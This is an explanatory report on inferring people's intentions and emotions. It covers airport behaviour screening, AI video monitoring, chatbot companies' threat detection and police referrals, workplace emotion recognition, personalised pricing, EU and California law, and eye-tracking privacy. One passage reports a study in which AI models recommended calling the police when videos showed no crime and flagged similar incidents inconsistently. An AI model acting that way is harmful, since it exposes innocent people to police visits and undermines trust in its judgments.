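After one check, the benefit of acting on a correct flag has to be about 101 times the harm of acting on a false one. After two independent checks, the benefit only has to be slightly larger than the harm. A flag that is right 1% of the time might therefore justify a kind question, but hardly a raid on someone's home.

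Nobody knows these probabilities well. If the police stop someone, they may never learn whether he would have acted, and a person who means a threat when he makes it may change his mind within hours.

### Behaviour screening at US airports

In 2003 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing a programme called SPOT, in which officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. By 2012 it had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports. *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the procedure. Officers watched an average passenger for less than 30 seconds and gave points for any of the 94 signs they had learned to recognise. Passengers who scored too many points had a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If they then showed more signs,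 or the search found something like a forged document, the officers called the police.

The auditors found little evidence that the signs worked. In the four reviews they examined, which covered more than 400 studies, people who judged by behaviour identified deception 54% of the time, barely better than chance. One review found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than others. In experiments, liars moved their hands and feet less, although many people believe that liars move them more. Of the 25 officers the auditors interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective.

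At 49 airports over two years, officers selected about 61,000 passengers for the search and conversation. They referred about 8,700 to the police, who arrested 365, or about 0.6% of those selected. The recorded reasons for arrest were forged documents, immigration status, outstanding warrants, suspected drugs, undeclared currency and "other". The bag search was a fairly independent second check, but mostly for offences other than the one the programme was meant to prevent. GAO cites a 2008 study for the Department of Defense that objected to counting the discovery of drug smugglers as success in finding terrorists.

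The best evidence for SPOT came from a 2011 government study, in which SPOT officers identified more high-risk passengers, such as those with forged documents, than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers had been selected at random, and at some airports chose them. A small study of a similar programme abroad suggests why this matters. Passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than random ones to face further questioning, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who looked similar. They concluded that the programme's apparent success was mainly due to profiling.

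GAO recommended limiting funding for SPOT, on which the TSA had spent about $900 million by 2012. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the TSA, disagreed. In 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from the TSA until it reported evidence for the signs. The TSA cut its list to 36 signs, which still included the way a passenger swallows and how wide their eyes are open, and submitted 178 sources to support it. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of these sources provided valid evidence, for 8 of the 36 signs. Most of the others were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. The TSA ended SPOT as a separate programme in fiscal year 2017 and, according to GAO, moved about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening.

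### Cameras that watch for trouble

Software can analyse camera footage of a person continuously, for much longer than 30 seconds. Some companies sell systems that they say can spot theft, violence or a person at risk of suicide. To support such a claim, an operator would have to count how many alerts were right and how many incidents the system missed. Police forces often start using AI before anyone has done this. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) describes a program that forces across the UK use to identify knives from photographs, although nobody has measured its accuracy in the field. It also cites two US police departments that routinely used software to analyse body-camera audio without assessing its accuracy. In Trenton, New Jersey, AI-powered cameras already track pedestrians and motorists, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some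 wait for regulations and proof* (2026).

Independent tests have mostly covered recognising what is already happening, which is easier than prediction. For *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania collected 185 hours of public footage from US police body cameras. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026), 33 students marked when an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. The researchers tested 12 general-purpose AI models. On one-minute clips, the best were right roughly 77% of the time and the worst 11%. Even the better models struggled to tell when a weapon was out.

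Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers didn't test the specialised products that police departments buy. Mustafa and Husain tried newer models on 27 British recordings, 118 minutes in total. Their best system combined several programs, including GPT-5. Even so, the recordings did not support 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. Most of the recordings showed serious incidents that had reached the news, so results on routine footage might differ. A system that predicts violence has to work from much weaker signs than a drawn gun.

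A model also has to decide what deserves an alert. *As an AI Language Model, “Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police”* (2024) tested this with videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras. MIT EECS's *Study*, a summary of the work, reports that models sometimes recommended calling the police when a video showed no crime. A model might flag one car break-in but not a similar one, and different models often gave different answers about the same video. Those models are now old, but the airport auditors were also concerned about inconsistent referrals.

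Suppose 20,000 passengers use a railway station each day, and only one in a whole year arrives intending to end their life. A camera system that wrongly flags 1% of passengers would send staff 200 false alerts a day, or 73,000 a year. Each false alert does little harm if staff just ask the passenger whether they are all right. But staff couldn't keep checking 200 people a day, and they might ignore the alert about the person at risk.

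### What chatbot companies look for

A chatbot company has better evidence than a camera operator, because people sometimes write down what they intend to do. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how the company searches for such messages. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, analyse what users write and how they behave. When a tool flags a conversation or account, trained staff read the messages in context and consider the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation.

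OpenAI informs the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This doesn't require the user to have named a victim, a method and a time. Users can appeal a ban, but a successful appeal can't undo any police visit that has already taken place.

OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. ChatGPT gives them details of local crisis services and encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not automatically refer these cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notification if the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. They receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe, and can't read the conversations.

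OpenAI also predicts which users are under 18. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said it was working to give these users less information that could be misused for violence, even if their chats showed no violent intent. Being under 18 is much more common than planning a murder, so these predictions should be right more often. They may still affect many adults, since age is one of the harder facts to infer from text. If 10% of users were under 18 and the predictions were right 90% of the time for minors and adults alike, half of the restricted users would be adults. Adults could prove their age, but they would have to give the company more personal data.

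In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The announcement included no breakdown, and Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that there was no baseline to compare the figure with. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the tools flagged, how many of those were read by staff, and what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027.

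Less is public about Anthropic's practice. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company reported two conversations with its chatbot Claude to the police within six weeks, and that it has published no threshold for such reports. One user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a woman in Florida faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

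### Two users whom OpenAI flagged

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems detected an account that appeared to break its rules on violence. The company banned the user but did not tell the police. Canadian police allege that in February 2026 the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI had judged that the case fell below its standard for a referral. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later told the community he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not reported the account. The oracore.dev opinion piece *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test* argues for a lower threshold and faster reports.

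In March 2026, a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up. His messages soon turned to rape and murder, and he wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of *USA Today*'s reporting, says that one officer saw rehearsal and planning in the messages, which could more mildly have been read as venting.

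The police then visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. The messages were close to the independent second check in the arithmetic, because they were evidence of how he behaved outside the chatbot. In August, the man pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill. He received eight years' probation and no prison sentence.

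These cases are a poor guide to how often such reports are right, because a false report that ends with an embarrassing conversation probably doesn't make the news, while a report that leads to an arrest does, as does a missed warning before a massacre.

### The arguments over reporting

The strongest reason to report a threat is that the person in danger may not know about it. The Florida man told ChatGPT that his former girlfriend was unaware of his threats, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). The article compares the company's position with that of a therapist under the Tarasoff principle, which comes from a California court's ruling that therapists may have a duty to protect someone a patient threatens. A company that has read a detailed plan to kill someone can't easily justify not reporting it.

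Still, neither case proves that a report saved a life or would have saved one. Nobody knows whether the Florida man would have carried out his plan. A warning to the Canadian police would have come eight months before the attack, and they might not have had grounds to hold anyone for that long. The Canadian case does show that a ban can be a poor compromise. It stops someone from using the chatbot, but it doesn't warn a potential victim, and the company may no longer be able to see whether the danger is growing.

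Reports can also harm innocent people. Futurism asks how OpenAI would stop "swatters", who could impersonate someone and type violent threats to get armed police sent to that person's home. Even an honest report can lead to a frightening visit over a short story or a bad joke. At the airports, officers had met the passengers they referred to the police, and 96% of those passengers were still not arrested.

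Another objection is that people will stop seeking help. Huxiu's article warns that users who fear surveillance may censor themselves, so that those who most need help stay hidden. A man who is frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot because he can't face telling a person. This objection is plausible but hard to measure, since people who keep quiet leave no record. Asking users whether they approve of monitoring would not settle it. Yusaku Fujii, a Japanese professor who studies street cameras, counts people as accepting surveillance only if they also take the same routes, look things up, speak and attend gatherings as they did before. His own trial of 11 cameras, described in *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026), falls short of this standard because residents gave positive opinions but nobody measured their behaviour.

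The purpose of monitoring may also widen. Fujii describes an operator who says he needs footage to find a missing child and then uses it for something else. An independent record-keeper who saw only the stated purpose would approve the request, so Fujii proposes unannounced audits that compare the request with what the operator released. Chat records can also be used for other purposes. OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These were separate from the company's own referrals. US law lets companies volunteer data in an emergency but, as Huxiu's article points out, doesn't set specific safety standards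 for when they should.

The evidence supports reporting a specific, credible threat against an identifiable person, especially if the police can check it against something outside the chat. The evidence for reporting people just because their conversations are dark or angry is much weaker. A lower threshold for reporting might have caught the Canadian case, but it would also mean reporting more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

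### Offering help before calling the police

Under the rule for when to act, one flag can justify a message but not a police report. In another invented example, a short message with a helpline number does 200 times as much good to someone who needs it as harm to someone who doesn't. A police visit does only 20 times as much good in a real case as harm in a false one, because an unnecessary visit can be so frightening. If a flag is right about 1% of the time, the benefit has to be at least 101 times the harm, so the chatbot should show the message but the company should not call the police. After two independent checks, both actions are justified.

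Suicidal thoughts are also much more common than plans to kill, so the same detector would be right more often. If 1 user in 1,000 were considering suicide, a 99% accurate detector would be right about 9% of the people it flagged. Messaging everyone flagged would then be worthwhile if the benefit to a suicidal user were more than about ten times the harm of a needless message. Needless messages still do some harm, since users may learn to ignore them. Telling a parent is a step between sending a message and filing a police report, and the harm depends on the family. It could be serious if a teenager is distressed because of that parent.

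Reporting a user to the police also requires much more surveillance than offering a helpline. A chatbot has to process every message to answer it, and it can offer a helpline in the same conversation without storing the inference or showing it to anyone. To make a police report, the company has to keep the conversation, let staff read it, and work out who and where the user is. OpenAI says some dangers become clear only over a long conversation or several separate ones, which gives it a reason to analyse more of everyone's history. That means monitoring people who have done nothing wrong, even if no human reads most of their messages.

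When a message is flagged, the chatbot can ask the user what they meant as a second check. A novelist can explain that she is writing a murder scene, and someone in despair may accept help. A person who intends to hurt someone can lie, so a reassuring answer doesn't prove that there is no danger. But answering takes an innocent user only a few seconds, and it gives a reviewer more evidence than the flagged message alone.

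## How do employers and sellers use these inferences, and what does the law allow?

Employers and sellers usually want to infer ordinary things, such as whether a worker sounds impatient or a shopper is about to leave. These states are more common than plans for violence, so a larger share of the flags will be right. But the worker or shopper often gains nothing from the inference and may never learn about it. Laws in the EU and California now restrict some of these uses. The EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions covers only certain kinds of signal, while the reach of the law that California's governor signed on 30 September 2026 depends mostly on what the software infers.

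### Mood and attention at work

Employers electronically monitor two in three US workers, according to the California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026), which also finds consistent links between monitoring and stress, anxiety and depression. These links don't prove that monitoring causes the distress, since employers may watch stressful jobs more closely. The two-in-three figure includes ordinary tracking of what workers do, so it doesn't show how many employers try to infer moods.

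Even with a plain activity record, someone has to infer what the gaps mean. *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for California's legislators, cites documents that Amazon workers filed with the US labour board. The documents describe handheld scanners that track packages and record every minute a worker spends off task. One worker said that 30 such minutes in a day could lead to a written warning, and 120 could lead to dismissal. The minutes included trips to the toilet and walks to the wrong workstation, so a manager who assumes that a gap means idleness will sometimes be wrong.

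Software in some call centres analyses how workers sound and prompts them during the call to be happier or more empathetic. The California Federation of Labor Unions says MetLife and Humana used such a tool from Cogito, now part of Verint, and that supervisors received reports on which workers had needed the most prompts. The federation sponsored California's bill, so it had a reason to choose unflattering examples. In the tests by El-Tawil and colleagues, speech programs could estimate how excited people sounded to observers, but not how excited they felt. Such estimates may be enough for an employer that cares only about what the customer hears, but they are a poor basis for concluding that a worker has a bad attitude.

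Other tools analyse words. Teramind lets its 10,000-plus client companies set a threshold for alerts about "toxic" language and decide what to do when someone crosses it.

A few employers have tried brain sensors. SmartCap, a headband for miners and truck drivers, measures the brain's electrical activity to detect fatigue. LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* describes projects in which Dell used readings from Emotiv's sensors to personalise breaks, SAP used them to personalise training, and the property company JLL studied office layouts. Emotiv says all three were experiments, and that it opposes covert or coercive monitoring. Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who advises lawmakers on mental privacy, told CalMatters, which first published the article, that brain data currently reveals less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or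 heart rate.

The evidence is weaker for products that companies have only advertised or tried to patent. Affectiva's website promises "a complete and nuanced understanding of human behavior, actions, and thoughts", which goes far beyond what the research on faces supports. The union federation says that Perceptyx, a staff survey company, has claimed it could build a "union vulnerability index" showing which groups of workers were most likely to unionise. This suggests the company thought employers might buy such an index, but doesn't show that any employer used one. A Microsoft patent application published in 2020 describes scoring meetings partly from body language and facial expressions, but an application doesn't show that the product exists. Companies also withdraw features. HireVue, which sells video interview software, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces.

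Data collected at work may also leave the workplace. Researchers from four universities examined nine widely used monitoring platforms to see whether workers' data reached data brokers. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* reports that the data is being shared. A worker who accepts time tracking as part of the job has not agreed to let another company profile her, so sharing her data violates contextual integrity even if every record is accurate.

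### Individual prices and chatbot adverts

FTC staff examined documents from six intermediary firms, which had at least 250 clients, from grocery shops to clothing retailers. The firms' tools could use cursor movements and abandoned baskets to choose what a shopper sees. In one of the staff's hypothetical examples, software identifies a shopper as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of her search results. The price of each thermometer stays the same, but she is likely to pay more. A seller can also give hesitant shoppers a discount, so confident shoppers pay more for the same goods.

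The client count shows that retailers buy these services, but not how often they use them to set a price for a particular person. Price differences alone don't prove individual pricing either. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative reported that volunteers shopping on Instacart at the same time saw different prices for about three-quarters of the groceries tested. Some prices were up to 23% higher than others for the same item. Instacart said the differences came from random tests that did not use personal data, and it ended the tests soon after. To detect individual pricing, researchers would have to create shopper profiles with different browsing histories, use them to request the same product at the same moment many times, and check whether the prices varied with the histories.

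Since November 2025, New York has required most sellers that use personal data to set an individual price to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". EU consumer law also requires online sellers to tell shoppers when they have automatically personalised a price. A shopper who sees such a notice can look elsewhere, but she doesn't know whether the seller inferred that she was rich, in a hurry or desperate.

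Chatbot companies have begun using conversations to choose adverts. In October 2025, Meta announced that from that December it would use people's conversations with its assistant to personalise adverts and other content on its apps. The change would not apply in some places, including the EU and the UK. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see adverts for boots. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026 and said that advertisers would not see the conversations.

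Showing an advert for boots below a question about boots requires almost no inference, but targeting adverts using months of conversation requires a profile of the user, which could contain the kinds of errors and stereotypes found in the study of ChatGPT histories. Meta says it does not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target adverts. That rule is harder to apply when a request hints at an illness without naming it.

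### The EU AI Act's rules

The EU AI Act's category of emotion recognition covers inferences about both emotions and intentions, but only those drawn from biometric data. Article 3 defines biometric data as data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the definition in the EU's data protection law, it does not require that the data could identify the person.

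The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat typing rhythm as biometric data, because it records how a person's body behaves, but they don't treat the typed text that way. Software that infers anger from how someone types is therefore an emotion recognition system, while software that infers it from the wording of an email is not. Detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the software also infers that the person is happy. Fatigue doesn't count as an emotion or an intention. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the AI Act differently.

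Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment too, so an employer may not use AI to score how nervous a job applicant looks. Under the guidelines, the exceptions are narrow. An employer can't justify general monitoring of stress or burnout as a health measure, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not preventing theft.

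The ban mentions only emotions, although the definition also includes intentions. Taken literally, the ban would not stop an employer from using a camera to infer that a worker was about to resign. But emotions and intentions are hard to separate in practice, since such a system would probably look for signs of boredom or resentment.

The workplace ban also protects workers but not customers. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but it may track a caller's anger to help the employee respond. A call recording contains both voices, so a company that buys the tool to analyse customers can easily misuse it on its staff.

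The Act classes the emotion recognition it permits as high-risk, so providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data and allow for human oversight. AI that evaluates workers' performance or behaviour is also high-risk in most cases, even if it uses only text. Under Article 50, anyone using an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for some police uses. This could affect online shops, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions. If cursor movements count as biometric data, as typing rhythm does, a shop that uses them to infer that someone is about to leave would have to tell its visitors. The shop could argue that they don't count, because the cursor's path depends more on the layout of the page than on the visitor's body.

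Two other bans in Article 5 apply to any AI system, whatever data it uses:

- AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation

Both bans require that the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A single pop-up about a football match, from the betting site in the FTC staff's example, would probably not meet that test. A system that learned to show pop-ups to people in serious debt would come much closer. An e-book shop that secretly favours sponsored titles could influence most of its customers without breaking either ban, because buying a bad book does them little harm.

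The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duty to tell people about emotion recognition and most of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and staff monitoring. It did not propose delaying the duty to tell people about emotion recognition.

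### California's AB 1883

The final text of AB 1883, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using workplace surveillance tools with AI on their employees to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data. A surveillance tool is anything that collects data about employees' activities, communications, bodies or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. Neural data is information obtained by measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, not inferred from other kinds of information. It includes brain waves recorded by a headband, but not a guess, based on camera images of someone's face, that she is concentrating.

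The definition is harder to apply to other sensors. A skin sensor measures sweat, which varies with nerve activity, so it measures nerve activity only indirectly. A wristband that detects the electrical activity of muscles is similarly hard to classify. If an employer used either device to estimate stress, the ban on inferring emotional states might apply even if the definition didn't cover the device.

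The law covers public and private employers but exempts some aircraft, space, defence and national security work when federal rules or contracts make the tool reasonably necessary. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, and courts can award punitive damages and order an employer to stop. The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but Barnes & Thornburg notes that violations might be counted per employee, per use or per incident. For a call centre that monitored 200 employees on 250 days, the maximum would be $100,000 if each employee counted as one violation, but $25 million if each employee counted as one violation per day.

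Earlier drafts went much further. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces the versions and the official list of what the Senate changed:

| Subject | Before the Senate's changes | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Legally protected activity, such as organising a union | Ban on inferring it | No rule |
| Protected status, such as religion or disability | Ban on inferring it | No rule |
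| Way of walking | Ban on drawing inferences from it | No rule |
| Facial recognition | Ban on inferences used to discipline or fire someone | No rule |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |
| Lawsuits by workers or their unions | Allowed | Right removed |

A late change also replaced a ban on AI tools "capable of" inferring emotions with a ban on using them for that purpose. An employer can therefore keep a camera system with an emotion-inference feature if it doesn't use that feature on employees. This is fairer to employers that buy general-purpose software, but violations will be harder for inspectors to prove.

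A companion law, SB 947, partly fills one of the gaps. It forbids employers from using an automated system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then penalising them, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An employer could apparently still make the prediction if no penalty followed. SB 947 also forbids employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. When the system is the main basis for the decision, the employer has to notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the data used. An earlier draft would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of that data. These rules start on 1 July 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

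### What employers and unions argued

Business groups and local governments objected mainly that the drafts were too broad. They argued that a ban on identifying workers engaged in protected activity might have outlawed ordinary security cameras, which keep recording during a strike. Local governments had the same worry about key fobs, ID badges and messaging software. These were reasonable objections to the wording at the time, and the legislature later removed the clause.

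The business groups also wanted to keep tools that detect unsafe driving, shouting or calls for help, and tools that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Many of these can work without inferring anyone's emotions. For example, a microphone can detect a loud noise, and a camera can detect a driver looking at a phone. A tool that labels a worker "hostile" is harder to defend, because the law forbids that kind of inference.

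The unions argued that emotion recognition may misinterpret cultural differences and wrongly label some people's speech as aggressive. They also described constant analysis of workers' faces, heart rate and sweat as an invasion in itself. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued more broadly that workers sell their labour, and that employers can meet their legitimate needs without access to workers' private thoughts and feelings. This is the stronger argument for a ban, because it would still apply if better software eliminated the errors.

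Consent would be a weak substitute for a ban, since a worker who refuses a headband may fear losing her job. The case against a ban is strongest for safety tools. A miner might reasonably want a headband that wakes him before he drives a truck off the road, especially if only he received the readings. But SmartCap's maker says the data belongs to its customer, which can set up its own reports. Alexander Kies, a researcher at RWTH Aachen University, expects employers to use the data first to prevent fatigue and then to make management decisions.

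### A face camera, a text-mood score and a fatigue alarm

The two bans differ most for software that analyses ordinary messages. The table covers employers' use of each tool on their own employees, and lists fatigue alarms separately by sensor type.

| Tool | EU workplace ban | AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that infers mood from faces | Applies, except for medical or safety reasons | Applies, with an unclear exception for safety |
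| Program that scores mood from the text of messages | Does not apply | Applies |
| Camera that detects fatigue | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Headband that detects fatigue from brain waves | Does not apply | Depends on the safety clause |

A program that scores mood from the wording of messages falls outside the EU ban because wording isn't biometric data. If the program also analysed typing rhythm to infer mood, the ban would apply. California's law isn't limited to biometric data, since it defines a surveillance tool to include anything that collects employees' communications. This may prove to be the most important difference between the two laws, because text is easy to collect without a special sensor.

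The Commission's guidelines extend the EU ban to recruitment, whereas AB 1883 protects only current employees. A Californian company could apparently still analyse the faces of job applicants it interviews, subject to other laws.

AB 1883 doesn't define an emotional state, but tiredness probably isn't one. The headband is a harder case because it collects neural data, whatever the employer infers from it. AB 1883 allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. This could mean that safety tools are exempt even if they collect neural data, or that employers may use safety tools only if they don't collect it. LAist describes the bill the first way, and Barnes & Thornburg reads it the second way.

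The drafts of AB 1883 don't settle whether a Californian mine can use the headbands, so a court or the Labor Commissioner may have to decide. The April draft allowed safety tools only if their AI didn't make inferences from emotions, neural data or certain other information. The Senate deleted that condition in July, which suggests it wanted a broader exception. The official summary of the July draft also described safety uses as exempt, but the August summary did not. AB 1883 also doesn't require the mine to delete the readings, whereas the EU does require this for the drowsiness and distraction warnings that new cars must have.

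### The legal status of an inference

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An inference can be personal data even if it is an opinion or is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the candidate's personal data because they related to him and could affect him. A label such as "disengaged" in an employee's file also relates to the employee and could affect them. But in *YS and Others* (2014), the Court had held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. A company might rely on *YS* to withhold the reasoning behind a score.

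The GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as data revealing health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The Court has interpreted this broadly in three cases:

- In *OT* (2022), it held that publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal sexual orientation indirectly.
- In *Meta Platforms* (2023), it held that data about visits to certain websites could be sensitive, whether or not what it revealed was correct.
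- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines were health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else.

These rulings suggest that an inferred illness is sensitive even when the inference is uncertain, so "seems depressed" may well be health data. An ordinary mood such as boredom probably isn't sensitive, because the GDPR doesn't list emotions. Biometric data is sensitive under the GDPR only when someone uses it to identify a person uniquely. A mood detector that uses typing rhythm can therefore fall under the AI Act's ban even when the typing data isn't sensitive under the GDPR.

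Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that European law gives people too little control over what others conclude about them. Someone can correct a wrong address, but may have no effective way to challenge a prediction that she is unreliable. They propose a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify and affect important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to show that:

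- the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
- the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

People could then challenge an inference that failed this test. An employer that used webcam footage to choose whom to promote would struggle to pass it. The employer would have to explain why facial movements should affect a promotion, then show that the program's labels matched what workers felt. But judging what counts as an acceptable basis would be difficult, and companies would probably try to keep their methods secret.

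The Court has since given people more protection, but it hasn't created this right. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a company can't always escape the rules by leaving the final step to someone else. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people can demand a meaningful explanation of how such a decision used their data. An explanation may help someone find a mistake, but the right to one doesn't require the company to have had good evidence.

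California's consumer privacy law treats inferences as personal information when a business uses them to profile someone, and has covered neural data since 2025. It applies to employees as well as customers, but not to public employers or many small firms, as Oakland Privacy pointed out. According to KFF Health News, the laws in Colorado, California and Montana aimed to protect neural data itself, not to regulate the AI that interprets it. AB 1883 goes further for employees by banning employers from using AI tools to collect neural data, whatever they plan to do with it.

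### Fines so far

AB 1883 is not yet in force, so no employer has paid a penalty under it. The best-documented European fines come from data protection law. In December 2023 France's data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, partly for tracking how long each worker's scanner had been inactive. The authority objected that such precise records could force workers to justify every short break.

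In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €650,000 at the time, over its use of AI to detect emotions in recorded customer service calls. The bank used the results to decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back and to assess its staff. The authority found that the bank had not properly told callers about the analysis, and ordered it to stop analysing their emotions.

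## Can technical measures limit what is inferred?

The French and Hungarian fines came after the companies had analysed people's work and phone calls. Technical measures can act earlier, by stopping a signal from reaching a company or by removing the parts that the company doesn't need. They work best when the private information is irrelevant to the task. A headset, for example, has to track where its wearer is looking but doesn't have to identify the wearer.

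### Giving apps a result instead of the gaze stream

An app that lets people choose buttons by looking at them needs only their choices. *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (David-John, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a "gatekeeper", a layer of software between the eye tracker and the apps. An app could request the length of time the user had looked at a certain rectangle, and the gatekeeper would return that time without any gaze points.

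Apple's Vision Pro does something similar, passing on which item the user selected but not the gaze data. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) reports that other headsets are more open. Apps can get raw gaze data from the Meta Quest Pro and the Varjo XR-4, while Samsung's Galaxy XR has separate permissions for coarse and fine eye tracking.

Using a camera whose pictures people can't recognise may not stop software from identifying the wearer. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, simulated a camera with no lens, whose images look nothing like an eye. A program still identified which of 36 people was in an image 96.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for ordinary pictures. Six numbers describing the eye's position and the picture's brightness and contrast were enough for 95.5% accuracy. The program may therefore have recognised how each headset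 sat on the face that day, and it might do worse on another day.

Ordinary eye cameras also record the iris, whose texture is as distinctive as a fingerprint. *Trade-offs in Privacy-Preserving Eye Tracking through Iris Obfuscation* (2025) compared ways to hide it and found that none was best overall. Lowering the resolution hid the iris well but made it harder for software to locate the pupil.

### Rounding, noise and differential privacy

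If an app needs continuous gaze data, software can make the data less precise. Vimalkanth and Mitra divided the field of view into 128 cells and released only the cell that the person was looking at. This cut the rate of correctly identifying people from 72.6% to 38.1%, compared with 2.8% for guessing. The average gaze error rose only from 7.14° to 7.43°, but the original estimates were already poor. Each cell was 7.5° high and about 5.6° wide, so rounding to a cell moves a point by roughly 2.5° on average, which would be a serious loss for a tracker accurate to 1°. The detail that rounding removes also has to stay private, because it identified people 62.1% of the time by itself.

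Another method is to add random noise to each gaze point. David-John and colleagues used it to cut the identification rate from 85% to 30% among 18 people. They also report that noise and similar methods added less than 1.5° of error when a program predicted where people would look next, but they measured that error on a different set of recordings, in which they could hardly identify anyone even without noise. The two results therefore don't show how much prediction error would accompany the drop in identification from 85% to 30%.

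Neither rounding nor this kind of noise guarantees a limit on what an attacker can learn. Differential privacy does. *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy* (2018) explains it with a database of reading behaviour to which a woman called Alice may have contributed. If someone asks for an average, the answer should be almost the same with or without her data. Formally, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of possible answers S:

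P(answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, Alice's data can make any answer at most 1.1 times as likely. With ε = 5, it can make an answer up to 148 times as likely, so this setting offers hardly any protection.

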